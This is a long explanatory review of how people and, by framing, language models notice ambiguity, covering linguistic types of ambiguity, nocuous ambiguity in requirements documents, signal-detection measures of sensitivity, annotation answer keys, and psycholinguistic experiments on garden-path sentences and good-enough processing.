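# Do language models notice ambiguity where people do?

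## What ambiguity is and how noticing it is measured

The instruction "return the phone and computer accessories I bought" is ambiguous because it has two distinct readings. One person might return a phone and some computer accessories, while another might keep the phone and return some phone accessories and some computer accessories. Both would have followed the instruction, possibly without noticing that it could be read another way.

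Most ambiguity causes people no trouble, because they settle on a reading from context. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also have to settle on readings, and they increasingly do so while applying written rules to other people's text. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes online platforms that have models label posts as "hate speech" or "incitement", and AI laboratories that train models on principles containing words like "biased" and "legitimate". Whether a model notices ambiguity where a person would depends on what counts as ambiguity, what counts as noticing it, and whose answer counts as correct.

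### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

Linguists and philosophers use "ambiguous" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it can describe almost anything unclear. An ambiguous expression has more than one distinct meaning, while a vague expression has a single meaning whose boundary is unclear. "Tall" is vague because everyone knows which property it names, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. In *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, the linguist Thomas Wasow pictures meanings as regions in a space, where an ambiguous word picks out several regions and a vague word picks out one with fuzzy edges. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. For example, "trillion" means 10¹² or 10¹⁸, depending on the convention, and people also use it loosely for any very large number.

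Underspecification is a different case, in which the meaning is clear but a needed detail is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the example of its author, who has three sisters in three cities. Someone who hears that he is going to visit "one of my sisters" understands the sentence but doesn't know where he is going. The question "Who was the president?" has the same gap if it doesn't specify a year. Supplying the missing fact resolves both cases, whereas even a man's exact height doesn't settle whether he counts as tall.

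Linguists have tests for telling these apart. One is to see whether a word can be both applied to something and denied of it without contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true, if odd, because the two uses of "bank" can differ in meaning. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true, which suggests that "aunt" has one meaning that leaves open which side of the family she belongs to. The tests work well on easy cases but poorly on disputed ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers "no firm answers" beyond them. Words that matter in rules are often hard cases. "Harmful", in an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who has settled on emotional harm still has to decide how much distress counts as harm.

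### Where the readings come from

Lexical ambiguity arises when a single word has more than one meaning, such as "bat", which can be an animal or a baseball club. Structural ambiguity arises when the same words can be grouped in different ways. In "small men and women", the women may or may not be small, and "phone and computer accessories" is ambiguous in the same way. In referential ambiguity, a pronoun or other phrase could refer to more than one thing. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz could have poked either man. Scope ambiguity arises when it is unclear which part of a sentence governs another. "Everyone in the room speaks two languages" may mean that everyone speaks the same two languages, or only that each person is bilingual.

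Some ambiguities last and others are temporary. "Small men and women" is still ambiguous when the sentence ends, but "Put the apple in the bowl" is ambiguous only until the listener hears the rest. If the speaker adds "right now", the bowl is where the apple should go. If the speaker adds "onto the table", the bowl is where the apple already is. Until then, the listener must either keep both possibilities open or guess.

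Counted this way, ambiguity is nearly everywhere. Wasow reports that a computer system in the 1980s found 455 grammatical structures for "List sales of the products produced in 1973 with the products produced in 1972". "We saw a man with a telescope" has two structures, and adding "in a strange hat" after "man" raises the number to five. A tool that flagged every sentence with more than one possible structure would flag most of what people write, so researchers who wanted useful warnings had to ask which ambiguities mislead people.

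### Ambiguities that divide readers

The most developed answer comes from requirements engineering, the practice of writing down what software must do. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, showed computing professionals sentences from real requirements documents and asked what each pronoun referred to. For "Another feature of GRASS is its ability to use raster, or cell, data", 12 of 13 readers took "its" to mean GRASS, although "feature" is also grammatically possible. For "The MANUAL schema models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", seven chose the schema and six the system behavior. An ambiguity is nocuous if it splits readers in this way, since it can then cause misunderstanding, and innocuous if they all settle on the same reading.

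Taken strictly, that definition means one dissenter out of thirteen is enough to make an ambiguity nocuous. An earlier paper by the same group, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010), *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, avoids this with an adjustable threshold, refining an idea from Willis and colleagues (2008). The "certainty" of a reading is the share of readers who choose it, and an ambiguity is nocuous if no reading's certainty exceeds the threshold. Of 17 professionals who looked at "security and privacy requirements", 12 took both words to describe the requirements, one took only "privacy" to describe them, and four called the phrase ambiguous. The leading reading has a certainty of 12/17, or 71%, so the phrase is innocuous at a threshold of 60% and nocuous at 80%. Among 200 pronouns, fewer than eight were nocuous at thresholds of 40% or lower, while more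 than 60% were nocuous at thresholds of 90% or higher. Yang and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for safety-critical systems and a looser one for cookbooks.

Whether an ambiguity is nocuous therefore depends on the readers as well as the text. Engineers may all read a requirement the same way because they share a background, but the translator who later works on the user manual may read it differently.

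Ambiguity is unacknowledged when the reader takes one reading and is unaware of any other. For example, a requirement might call for converting a 24-bit image to an 8-bit image and "then display it". The customer wants to see the 24-bit image, the developer builds a system that shows the 8-bit one, and both have signed the document in good faith. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warned that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it. Don Gause's list of the five main sources of requirements failure, in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, includes "too much unrecognized disambiguation".

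People may miss the other reading of an ambiguous phrase even when they have a strong hint. Wasow gave his students a riddle in which a boat full of people passes under a bridge and comes out with "not a single person" on board, though nobody has left it. The answer is that everyone aboard is married. Only one of more than 100 students solved it, even though the course gave them every reason to suspect a trick of language.

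Ambiguity is dangerous when it divides readers who each see only one meaning. Unacknowledged ambiguity is often harmless because readers all settle on the same meaning. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could mean that the same person keeps crashing, but nobody reads it that way. Nocuous ambiguity, which readers interpret differently, is manageable when they acknowledge it, because they can ask what was meant. Nine of the 17 professionals marked "electrical characteristics and interface" as ambiguous, and the other eight divided evenly between the two readings.

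### Four things "noticing" can mean

Researchers have used at least four kinds of evidence that someone has noticed an ambiguity, and they do not always measure the same thing.

Some studies measure how ambiguity affects processing. People may slow down at an ambiguous word as they read, or show a characteristic brain response to it. The counterpart in a language model is a change in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In a 1995 experiment that Wasow describes, Tanenhaus and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they heard words with the same first syllable, such as "candy" and "candle". The listeners' eye movements reflected the brief period in which the sound fitted both words, but do not show whether they were aware of any uncertainty.

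Others look at the spread of readings across a group, as Yang and colleagues did, which doesn't require any individual to notice the ambiguity. The survey let readers answer that they were not sure, but none of the 13 did. Seven chose the schema and six chose the system behavior. Their answers together revealed an ambiguity that none of them reported. No reader could have discovered the split alone, because a reader can't see what the others understood.

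A more direct method is to ask readers whether the text is ambiguous, yes or no. This explicit judgment is probably what most people mean by noticing. It can occur without any spread. For example, a reader who has heard about the unlucky driver may agree that the sentence permits that reading but still read it the usual way.

Finally, people who notice an ambiguity can act on it. A listener might ask "Do you mean funny 'peculiar' or funny 'ha ha'?", or a speaker might pick a clearer phrase. Victor Ferreira and colleagues, whose work Wasow also reviews, had speakers describe one picture in an array so that a partner could identify it. When the array held both a baseball bat and a flying bat, speakers added a distinguishing word about 60% of the time and otherwise just said "bat". When it held two flying bats of different sizes, they added "big" or "small" 99% of the time. The speakers were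 plainly trying to be understood, but they often missed that "bat" could mean either the baseball bat or the animal.

People's behavior is an imperfect sign of whether they noticed an ambiguity. A reader who sees two meanings may guess, because asking takes time. A speaker may also produce a clear sentence without having noticed any risk of ambiguity. In an experiment by Haywood and colleagues, people told a partner to move objects such as a penguin in a cup. They used the clearer wording "the penguin that's in the cup" 10% more often when the scene made the shorter version confusing. But much of their clarity was imitation, since they used the clearer wording 28% more often when their partner had just used a "that's" phrase.

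### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

When a judge, human or machine, sorts texts into ambiguous and clear, the hit rate H is the share of ambiguous items that the judge calls ambiguous. H is nearly useless on its own, because a judge who calls everything ambiguous gets a perfect score. It has to be read together with the false-alarm rate F, the share of clear items that the judge calls ambiguous.

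Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, combines the two. It assumes that each item gives the judge an impression of ambiguity of some strength, and that the judge says "ambiguous" whenever the impression passes a cut-off. Two quantities then describe the judge, in the formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out:

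d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average impression that ambiguous items make and the average impression that clear items make. A judge with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. It is positive for a judge who is reluctant to say "ambiguous" and negative for one who says it readily.

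Suppose three judges each sort 100 ambiguous and 100 clear sentences.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentences called ambiguous | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Clear sentences called ambiguous | 10 | 60 | 2 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 0.59 | 2.05 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | −0.55 | 1.03 |

A and B have the same hit rate. For A, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. For B it is only 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, because B also flags most of the clear sentences. C has the lowest hit rate but separates ambiguous from clear sentences almost as well as A does, because C's hit rate is low mainly from requiring more evidence before flagging a sentence. Encouraging C to flag more sentences would therefore help, while encouraging B to do so would mostly add false alarms. Similarly, factory quality inspectors catch fewer faulty items later in a shift. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually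 because they become less ready to report a fault, so remedies aimed at eyesight or attention would not address the usual cause.

The measures assume that a judge's impressions of ambiguous items and of clear items follow bell curves of equal width. Checking this assumption requires graded ratings, because yes-or-no answers alone cannot confirm it. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so researchers often add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of items of each kind. A test made up entirely of ambiguous sentences has no false-alarm rate, so it cannot distinguish a sensitive judge from one that readily calls any sentence ambiguous.

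### Why there is no neutral answer key

These calculations all require knowing in advance which sentences are ambiguous. In a hearing test, the experimenter knows whether a tone played, but there is no such record for ambiguity, so researchers have taken their labels from linguists, from annotators' own judgments, or from disagreement among readers.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs. Each pair is labelled by whether the first sentence establishes the second, contradicts it or leaves it open, and a pair counts as ambiguous if different readings lead to different labels. Linguistics students proposed the readings, and the researchers settled the final labels. Even experts differ on the labels, as four of the researchers found when they labelled the same 50 pairs. Their agreement ranged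 from 0.44 to 0.65, depending on the label, on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then gave each ambiguous pair to nine crowdworkers, who had to choose a single answer. Agreement was 0.12. It rose to 0.67 when the sentences were rewritten to allow only one reading, which is good evidence that ambiguity had caused most of the disagreement. Between these two tasks, the workers saw possible interpretations and said which were plausible. They accepted 96.7% of the genuine ones, but also 46.7% of the distractors, which were loose paraphrases made by machine translation into Yorùbá and back. Treating these figures as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a criterion of about −0.9, so the workers could tell the two apart but were strongly biased towards saying yes. Some distractors may have been fair paraphrases, in which case the figures understate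 the workers' accuracy. The task was also easier than noticing ambiguity unaided, because the workers did not have to think of the second meaning themselves.

Linguists' labels and readers' votes can also differ. AmbiEnt marks "There will be more interesting seminars" as ambiguous between a greater number of seminars and better ones. Seven of nine workers gave the answer that fits the first meaning, so the ambiguity would count as innocuous under a 70% threshold.

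Disagreement between people is also an imperfect answer key for ambiguity, because people disagree for other reasons too. Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD*, cite an expert review of a large online collection in which players of a game had marked what expressions referred to. The experts found that only about 9% of the expressions were truly ambiguous, and attributed the remaining disagreement to mistakes and to limits of the labelling scheme and the interface. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) traces 31% of disagreements about how neighbouring sentences connect to inherent ambiguity, and 11% to annotators' errors. The 9% and 31% are not comparable, because the first is a share of all expressions and the second is a share of disagreements.

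Asking annotators to explain their answers helps distinguish ambiguity from mistakes. Nedoluzhko and colleagues asked three annotators what an expression referred to in each of 1,024 Czech passages, and why. All three agreed in 49% of cases. Agreement was low partly because the researchers had chosen difficult passages. In one car review, one annotator took "the vehicle itself" to mean the particular car the journalist tested, and another took it to mean the vehicle in general. Without their explanations, this disagreement could have looked like a mistake.

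Agreement can also mislead, because annotators sometimes give the same label while understanding the text differently, as *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out. For example, two people who disagree about the phone would both say that the instruction involves a trip to the shop.

The remaining method is to ask annotators what they find ambiguous. *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding* (2019) let annotators mark ambiguity explicitly and also collected several people's readings of the same expression to catch ambiguity they hadn't marked. This was sensible because annotators often disagree without marking anything as ambiguous. They can report only the meanings that came to mind, so an answer key built from their reports omits the ambiguities they didn't notice.

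The best answer key depends on the purpose. For a model that applies someone's rules, the most relevant key is probably the spread of readings among the people the rules serve, with follow-up questions to rule out careless mistakes. Linguists' labels are a better guide to which meanings the language allows, but a judge who matches them closely may still be poor at predicting where readers will disagree.

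## How people settle on one reading

People give each word in a sentence a meaning and a place in the structure as it arrives, so they often have to choose a reading before they have all the evidence. These choices usually happen too fast for anyone to describe, so psychologists study them mainly through timing, such as how long a reader looks at a word or takes to answer a question.

### Choosing the sense of a word

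In 1979 the psycholinguist David Swinney tested how listeners handle a word with two senses. They heard about a government building with a long history of problems, where a man "found several bugs in the corner of the room". Just as they heard "bugs", a string of letters appeared on a screen, and they pressed a button to show whether it was a real word. People recognize a word faster when they have just heard a related one, which psychologists call priming. Swinney timed responses to "ant", "spy" and the unrelated "sew" to test whether "bugs" had activated the insect sense, the microphone sense or both. The method is called cross-modal priming because participants hear the sentence but see the test word.

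After hearing "bugs", listeners recognized both "ant" and "spy" faster than "sew", even when the story mentioned "spiders, roaches and other bugs", which leaves little doubt about the sense. But when Swinney showed the test word three syllables later, only the sense that fitted the context still had an effect, so listeners had briefly activated both senses and then kept one. In 2003 Love, Maas and Swinney found a similar pattern with "pen", which can also mean a jail. The sentence was about an exam written in ink, yet people who spoke only English initially responded faster to both "pencil" and "jail". The effect was gone 700 milliseconds later.

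When the context doesn't show which sense of a word is meant, people make a best guess. According to *Recovery from misinterpretations during online sentence processing* (Blott, Rodd and colleagues), the guess depends on how common each sense is and which one the person met most recently. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* (MacGregor, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence that hearing a word in its rarer sense makes that sense easier to bring to mind tens of minutes or even hours later. Two people can therefore read the same word differently because they recently met it in different senses.

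### When the first choice is wrong

Blott and colleagues had 96 students read sentences such as "Sally worried that the ball was going to be too crowded" while a camera tracked their eyes. Readers tend to take "ball" as a toy until "crowded" shows that it is a dance. A comparison version replaced "ball" with "town", so readers had nothing to reinterpret. The students had to say whether each sentence made sense, and half of the sentences did not. One of these was about a "bird" that was going to be too crowded.

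The students accepted 92.2% of the sensible sentences with an unambiguous noun, but only 63.6% of those with an ambiguous one. When they accepted an ambiguous sentence, they took about 440 milliseconds longer to read it. They spent no more time at first on the ambiguous noun than on an unambiguous one, and the delay began just after "crowded". From there they looked back in 39% of the ambiguous sentences and 32% of the others, and they later spent about 34 milliseconds longer rereading the ambiguous noun.

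Blott and colleagues conclude that readers often did not bother to reinterpret the sentences. A pilot test suggested that students from the same pool knew the rarer senses, so not knowing them probably doesn't explain most of the errors. The task also made it easy to give up, because half of the sentences really were nonsense. Even so, a reader who rejects the sentence about the crowded ball has noticed that something is wrong, but blames the sentence instead of the sense they chose for "ball".

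Most of these nouns had one dominant sense, which may explain why "ball" itself caused no delay. Duffy, Morris and Rayner found in 1988 that readers do slow down at a word when its senses are about equally common and nothing earlier favors either.

It is less clear why some readers recover better than others. Blott and colleagues measured the students' vocabulary and their familiarity with authors' names, a rough guide to how much they read. Neither predicted how often the students accepted the ambiguous sentences. Students with larger vocabularies may have reacted to the conflict sooner, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Executive skills, such as controlling attention, seem to help. MacGregor and colleagues cite studies in which people with stronger executive skills coped better with ambiguous words, and other work in which people did worse on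 a visual task while they were reinterpreting a sentence.

Some readers may not notice the conflict. *No association between autistic traits and contextual influences on eye-movements during reading* (Caruana and Brock, 2014) describes a study of children with poor reading comprehension who did not slow down at a word that contradicted their first interpretation. The children may have been unaware of their mistake, but reading times alone cannot establish this. The 71 university students in Caruana and Brock's own study also showed no reliable slowdown at words such as "flying" in "The crane was slowly flying over the lake". A programming error lost the students' answers to the comprehension questions, so it is unknown how many had taken "crane" to mean the machine.

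### One structure or several

Readers face the same problem with sentence structure. In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", most people first think Anna is dressing the baby. Then they reach "played", which needs a subject, and "the baby" is the only candidate. This is a garden-path sentence, one whose beginning suggests a reading that its ending rules out.

According to the serial account, which Lyn Frazier and others developed in the 1970s, readers build one structure at a time and revise it only if it fails. They choose it by simple preferences, such as attaching new words to the phrase they are already reading. This explains why people slow down and look back at words like "played". It also fits Ferreira and Henderson's (1991) finding that recovery is harder when the noun is further from the word that exposes the error. Readers struggled when a phrase or clause came between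 the two, as in "the baby in the blue pyjamas", but adding adjectives before the noun, as in "the small cheerful baby", did little harm.

However, slowing down does not prove that a reader had committed to a single structure. Fujita points out in *On the parsing of garden-path sentences* that researchers had inferred an initial mistake from the slowdown without showing that the mistake caused it. A reader who had both structures in mind but favored the wrong one would also have trouble at "played".

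On the constraint-based account, readers consider several structures in parallel and weight them by whatever evidence they have, including how often "dress" takes an object and how often people dress babies. The structures compete, and reading slows when they are closely matched. The account predicts that meaning should influence the choice of structure from the start. Trucks seldom stop drivers, so "Even before the truck stopped the driver was getting nervous" should be less misleading than the same sentence with "police" in place of "truck". Stowe reported in 1989 that information of this kind eliminated the garden path, although later researchers questioned the method.

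Other experiments suggest that readers sometimes ignore evidence that should have settled which reading was right. Mitchell found that they try to treat a noun as the object of the preceding verb even when the verb cannot take one, as with "sneezed". He presented the sentences in an artificial way, but *Lexical guidance in sentence processing* (2001) reports a similar pattern when people read normally with their eyes tracked. *Ambiguity Resolution in Sentence Processing* (Pickering, Traxler and Crocker, 2000) reports, from three eye-tracking experiments, that readers do not always begin with the structure that a verb most often takes. This result counts against serial accounts in which frequency alone determines the first choice, and it weakens the case for frequency as a guide in general.

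Both accounts assume that readers usually finish with one complete structure. Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro questioned this in 2002. They proposed that comprehension is often just "good enough", meaning that readers build only as much structure and meaning as their task requires. A reader who needs to know only that the baby was playing may never work out whom Anna dressed.

### Why ambiguity can make reading faster

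The three accounts lead to different expectations about a sentence that stays ambiguous to the end:

"The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated."

Either woman could have done the scratching. If the two structures compete, this sentence should be slow to read because nothing in it rules either one out. A serial reader with a fixed preference should read it about as fast as a clear sentence that matches the preference. A good-enough reader might read it fastest by not deciding who did the scratching.

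Traxler, Pickering and Clifton (1998), in *Adjunct attachment is not a form of lexical ambiguity resolution*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences of this kind. For comparison, they changed "maid" to "son", so that "himself" could refer only to the son and "herself" only to the princess. People read the ambiguous version faster than either clear one. Van Gompel and colleagues (2001) found the same effect with a sentence in which a hunter "killed the dangerous poacher with the rifle". People read it faster than a version that replaced the poacher with a leopard, which could not have been carrying the rifle. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that evenly matched structures compete.

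Van Gompel and colleagues attributed the advantage to a race between the two structures. Readers start building both and adopt whichever they finish first, which varies from one occasion to the next. If the sentence is clear, some readers will have adopted the wrong structure and must revise it, but nobody has to revise an ambiguous sentence because either structure works. Suppose a share *p* of readers first choose the princess and revising takes *R* milliseconds. The average delay is then *pR* when "himself" refers to the son, (1 − *p*)*R* when "herself" refers to the princess, and zero when the sentence is ambiguous.

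Alternatively, readers of the ambiguous sentence may save time by not choosing a reading. They would understand that someone scratched herself in public but leave open who it was. The earlier experiments could not rule this out because participants never had to say who had done the scratching.

Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008), in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations. ("Underspecification" here means that the reader's interpretation is incomplete, not that the text is missing a detail.) They had 144 students read sentences one word at a time, pressing a button for each new word. The materials included 36 sets of sentences like those about the maid and the son. One group of 48 answered a question about the clause after every such sentence, such as "Did the princess scratch in public?" A second group always got an easy question,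 such as "Was anyone humiliated?" A third got easy questions only about once every 12 sentences.

If the race explanation is right, people should still read the ambiguous sentence faster than both clear ones, even if the questions change their overall reading speed, but they did not. The table compares reading times just after "himself" or "herself" with the delays that a race would produce. The predicted delays use *p* = 0.58 because 58% of answers about the ambiguous sentences favored the princess.

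| Sentence | Average delay in a race | Easy questions | Questions about the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| maid … herself (ambiguous) | 0 | Fastest | Fast |
| son … himself (the son) | 0.58*R* | Slower | Slowest |
| son … herself (the princess) | 0.42*R* | Slower | About as fast as the ambiguous sentence |

Readers who expected questions about the clause also read more carefully, spending an average of 586 milliseconds on the pronoun, against 449 and 472 in the groups with easy questions. Unlike those groups, they read the ambiguous sentence no faster than the one about the princess. A race between the readings could produce this result only if nearly everyone chose the princess first. But then reading times for the two clear sentences should also have differed in the groups with easy questions, and they did not.

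When the sentence was ambiguous, the students also took longer to answer questions about who had done the scratching. Swets and colleagues infer that many had not decided while reading and had to do so when asked. They acknowledge that the delay could also arise because people who are repeatedly asked the same kind of question start looking for a second reading after settling on a first.

Van Gompel and colleagues objected that readers must interpret a structure to know that it is impossible, so they cannot be interpreting only the clear sentences. Swets and colleagues replied that a quick check may be enough to rule a structure out. A reader can see that "himself" doesn't match "princess" without deciding which of two women "herself" refers to.

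The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. With easy questions, the advantage of the ambiguous sentence over the one about the princess was reliable across sentences but not across participants (p = 0.14). Logacev and Vasishth later fitted computational models to the same data. According to *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024), a review of 20 years of research, they concluded that readers rarely, if ever, leave the structure open, with an effect on answers in about 17% of trials. Logacev's doctoral dissertation reports a German experiment that favored the race over strategic incompleteness. In another experiment, the task changed how people handled ambiguity, which a simple race cannot explain, so Logacev proposes a new model to account for both results.

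The influence of the task is better established than its mechanism. Swets and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment in which ambiguity slowed people down when they had to relate a sentence to a context or write a continuation, but not when they only had to judge whether it was meaningful. Tan and Foltz (2020), whose study Frances summarizes, found both the ambiguity advantage and an effect of question type among Chinese learners of English.

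Working memory may also matter. Frances describes a Spanish eye-tracking study in which ambiguity sped up reading the most for people with low working memory. Those with high working memory committed to a structure more often, so they had to recover from more mistakes. Readers with more working memory may therefore be more likely to settle on a single reading early.

### Misreadings that survive the sentence

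Even readers who discover an error may not fully correct it. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) asked people questions after sentences such as the one about Anna. Participants correctly answered that the baby had played in the crib. But they also often said that Anna had dressed the baby, keeping part of their first reading, although the sentence actually means that she dressed herself. Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers may stop once they are satisfied that they have an appropriate interpretation.

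Critics objected that asking whether Anna dressed the baby could suggest the idea to someone who had not had it. Some answers might also be reasonable guesses. If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, he may well be hunting that deer, even if the sentence doesn't say so.

Later experiments addressed both objections. In *Lingering Misinterpretations in Garden-Path Sentences*, Patson, Darowski and colleagues (2009) had people paraphrase the sentences instead of answering questions, and the misreadings still appeared. Nakamura and Arai (2016), whose work Frances reviews, used Japanese sentences in which the first reading could not sensibly be inferred from the correct one, and the first reading still persisted.

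*Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether readers who misinterpret these sentences fail to build the right structure, or build it but keep the wrong idea anyway. In one experiment, people read a sentence that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". They slowed down at "himself", as expected if they had correctly taken the mother as the subject of "gave". In another, Frank was drying off when a dog relieved itself on a truck, but the wording at first suggested that he was drying the truck. Readers slowed down when the next sentence mentioned Frank drying himself, but not when the truck was replaced with grass, which people are unlikely to dry. Readers seem to have built the correct structure but kept the plausible misreading.

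Other findings complicate the idea that lingering errors come from too little effort. Qian, Garnsey and Christianson (2018) measured a brain response that researchers associate with reanalyzing a sentence, and found that it was no smaller when participants then answered wrongly. The real-life likelihood of the misread event predicted errors better than the brain response did. Chromý (2022) found that Czech readers of garden-path sentences made more mistakes even on questions unrelated to the initial misreading, which suggests that such sentences are simply hard to understand.

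People also get unambiguous sentences wrong. They may hear "The dog was bitten by the man" and report that the dog did the biting, because dogs usually bite men and not the reverse. But Bader and Meng (2018) found that German speakers could correctly judge whether a sentence was plausible and then misreport who had done what to whom. To judge plausibility they must have understood the roles, so the error probably arose when they tried to recall the sentence. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that someone misunderstood the sentence when they first heard or read it.

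### What this predicts about noticing

Frances found 531 works that had cited the 2002 paper on good-enough processing by November 2022, but only 21 that directly tested its claims in healthy adults. The best-supported claims are that some ambiguities stay unresolved and that people process more deeply when the task requires it. It is much less clear which shortcuts people use or how they know when to stop. Frances concludes that the idea is too vague to be falsifiable. For example, Chromý took his result as evidence against lingering misreadings, while Frances suggests that it could show people treating a clear sentence as if it were ambiguous.

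Whichever account is right, the timing results support the narrower prediction that readers will register a conflict between readings more readily than the mere existence of two. "Ball" caused no delay until the words around "crowded", and the sentence about the maid was, if anything, easier to read than the clear versions. The exceptions are words with evenly balanced senses and tasks in which readers are asked about the point left open. Reading speed can also change without awareness, so people may notice even less than their eye movements suggest.

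People can miss even a word that conflicts with the rest of a sentence if it suits the topic. Sanford and colleagues (2011), in work that Frances reviews, used sentences like one in which a court gives the victim a 10-year sentence. Such anomalies are hard to detect and did not produce the early brain response that follows an obviously unsuitable word. Readers have even fewer clues in an instruction to return "the phone and computer accessories". Both readings suit the topic and no later word contradicts either, so someone who has understood it one way has no reason to look for another.

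## When people notice ambiguity and when they miss it

An experimenter can give readers a reason to look for a second meaning. In 1967 the psychologists Donald MacKay and Thomas Bever told people that every sentence they were about to see was ambiguous, and timed how long they took to find the ambiguity. Some sentences contained a word with two senses. Others could be grouped in two ways, as in "The stout doctor's wife stayed at home", where either the doctor or the wife may be stout. The rest left it unclear who was doing what, as in "The mayor ordered the police to stop drinking", which could mean that the police must stop drinking or that they must stop other people from drinking.

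People noticed ambiguous words fastest, ambiguous groupings more slowly and ambiguous roles most slowly. MacKay and Bever had predicted this order from a linguistic theory in which role ambiguities exist only at a deeper level of grammar. But Prideaux and Baker (1976) noticed in *The Recognition of Ambiguity* that most of the sentences with ambiguous roles had two clauses, while nearly all the others had one, so people may have been slower with them because they were more complicated.

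Prideaux and Baker repeated the test with 30 students and 32 sentences, eight of which were unambiguous. Every sentence had 12 words and two clauses, and the students had seven seconds to decide whether it was ambiguous. Going by the individual scores, they missed about a third of the ambiguous words and nearly half of the ambiguous groupings and roles. The difference between groupings and roles was not significant. Prideaux and Baker did not report how often students called the unambiguous sentences ambiguous, so we don't know how well the students could tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

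Hoppe and Kess found a different order in *The Effect of Bias on Ambiguity Detection in the Presence of Context*. They timed 60 students on 21 sentences, and the students noticed ambiguity fastest when it involved roles, then words, then groupings. No kind of ambiguity seems to be reliably the easiest to notice, and the order probably depends a lot on the sentences used.

Hoppe and Kess told the students to find two meanings in each sentence and allowed them 90 seconds. The students failed in only 46 of 1,260 attempts, or less than 4%. Knowing that there was a second meaning must have helped, but so did the extra time. They needed about 12 seconds on average, so many would have failed under Prideaux and Baker's seven-second limit.

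### How context hides the second meaning

Some of Hoppe and Kess's students saw each sentence alone, while others first read a paragraph of about 70 words that supported one meaning. The paragraph before "He wears a light suit in summer", for example, might describe Mr. Jones's dislike of heavy wool or his taste for pale colors. Hoppe and Kess defined the more common meaning as the one that most students gave first when they saw the sentence alone. The table gives the average time, in seconds, that students took to find both meanings.

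| Context | Word | Grouping | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the common meaning | 19.2 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Supports the rarer meaning | 6.5 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| None | 9.3 | 20.7 | 13.4 |

Students took almost three times as long to notice that a word was ambiguous when the paragraph supported its common meaning as when it supported the rarer one. Hoppe and Kess suggest that the common meaning comes to mind without help, so readers think of both meanings when the context supplies the rarer one, but nothing prompts the rarer one when the context supports the common one. With ambiguous groupings of words, either kind of paragraph helped, and Hoppe and Kess do not explain the difference.

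People are slowest to notice that a word is ambiguous when it is used in its common sense and the surrounding text fits that sense. This is probably also the usual situation outside the laboratory, where no experimenter tells readers that a second meaning exists.

*The comprehension and verification of ambiguous sentences* describes an experiment in which forty undergraduates read a sentence and then judged whether a picture matched it. The task did not require them to look for ambiguity. When the picture showed the expected meaning, they were no slower with ambiguous sentences than with clear ones. They could also recover the other meaning when a picture showed it, but this took time, so people generally looked for a second meaning only when something prompted them.

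### Noticing ambiguity in one's own words

Speakers and writers already know what they mean, so they may find it even harder than listeners and readers do to see another reading. The source of the ambiguity also matters a lot. In picture-naming experiments, speakers naming a flying bat often said just "bat" when a baseball bat was also in view, but almost always added "big" or "small" when there was a second flying bat.

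Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005), in *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?*, distinguish nonlinguistic from linguistic ambiguity. Ambiguity is nonlinguistic when the objects themselves are alike, as two flying bats are. A speaker who looks at them can see, before choosing any words, that the description must say which one is meant. A flying bat and a baseball bat are linguistically ambiguous because they are different objects with the same English name. The speaker can discover this only by thinking of the name and checking what else it could refer to.

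Speakers sometimes made this check in time, but they were no more likely to do so when they were about to name the baseball bat as well. Once they had called the animal a "bat", though, they consistently avoided using the same word for the baseball bat. They reliably noticed the ambiguity only after producing it, which is too late for a listener who has to act on the first description.

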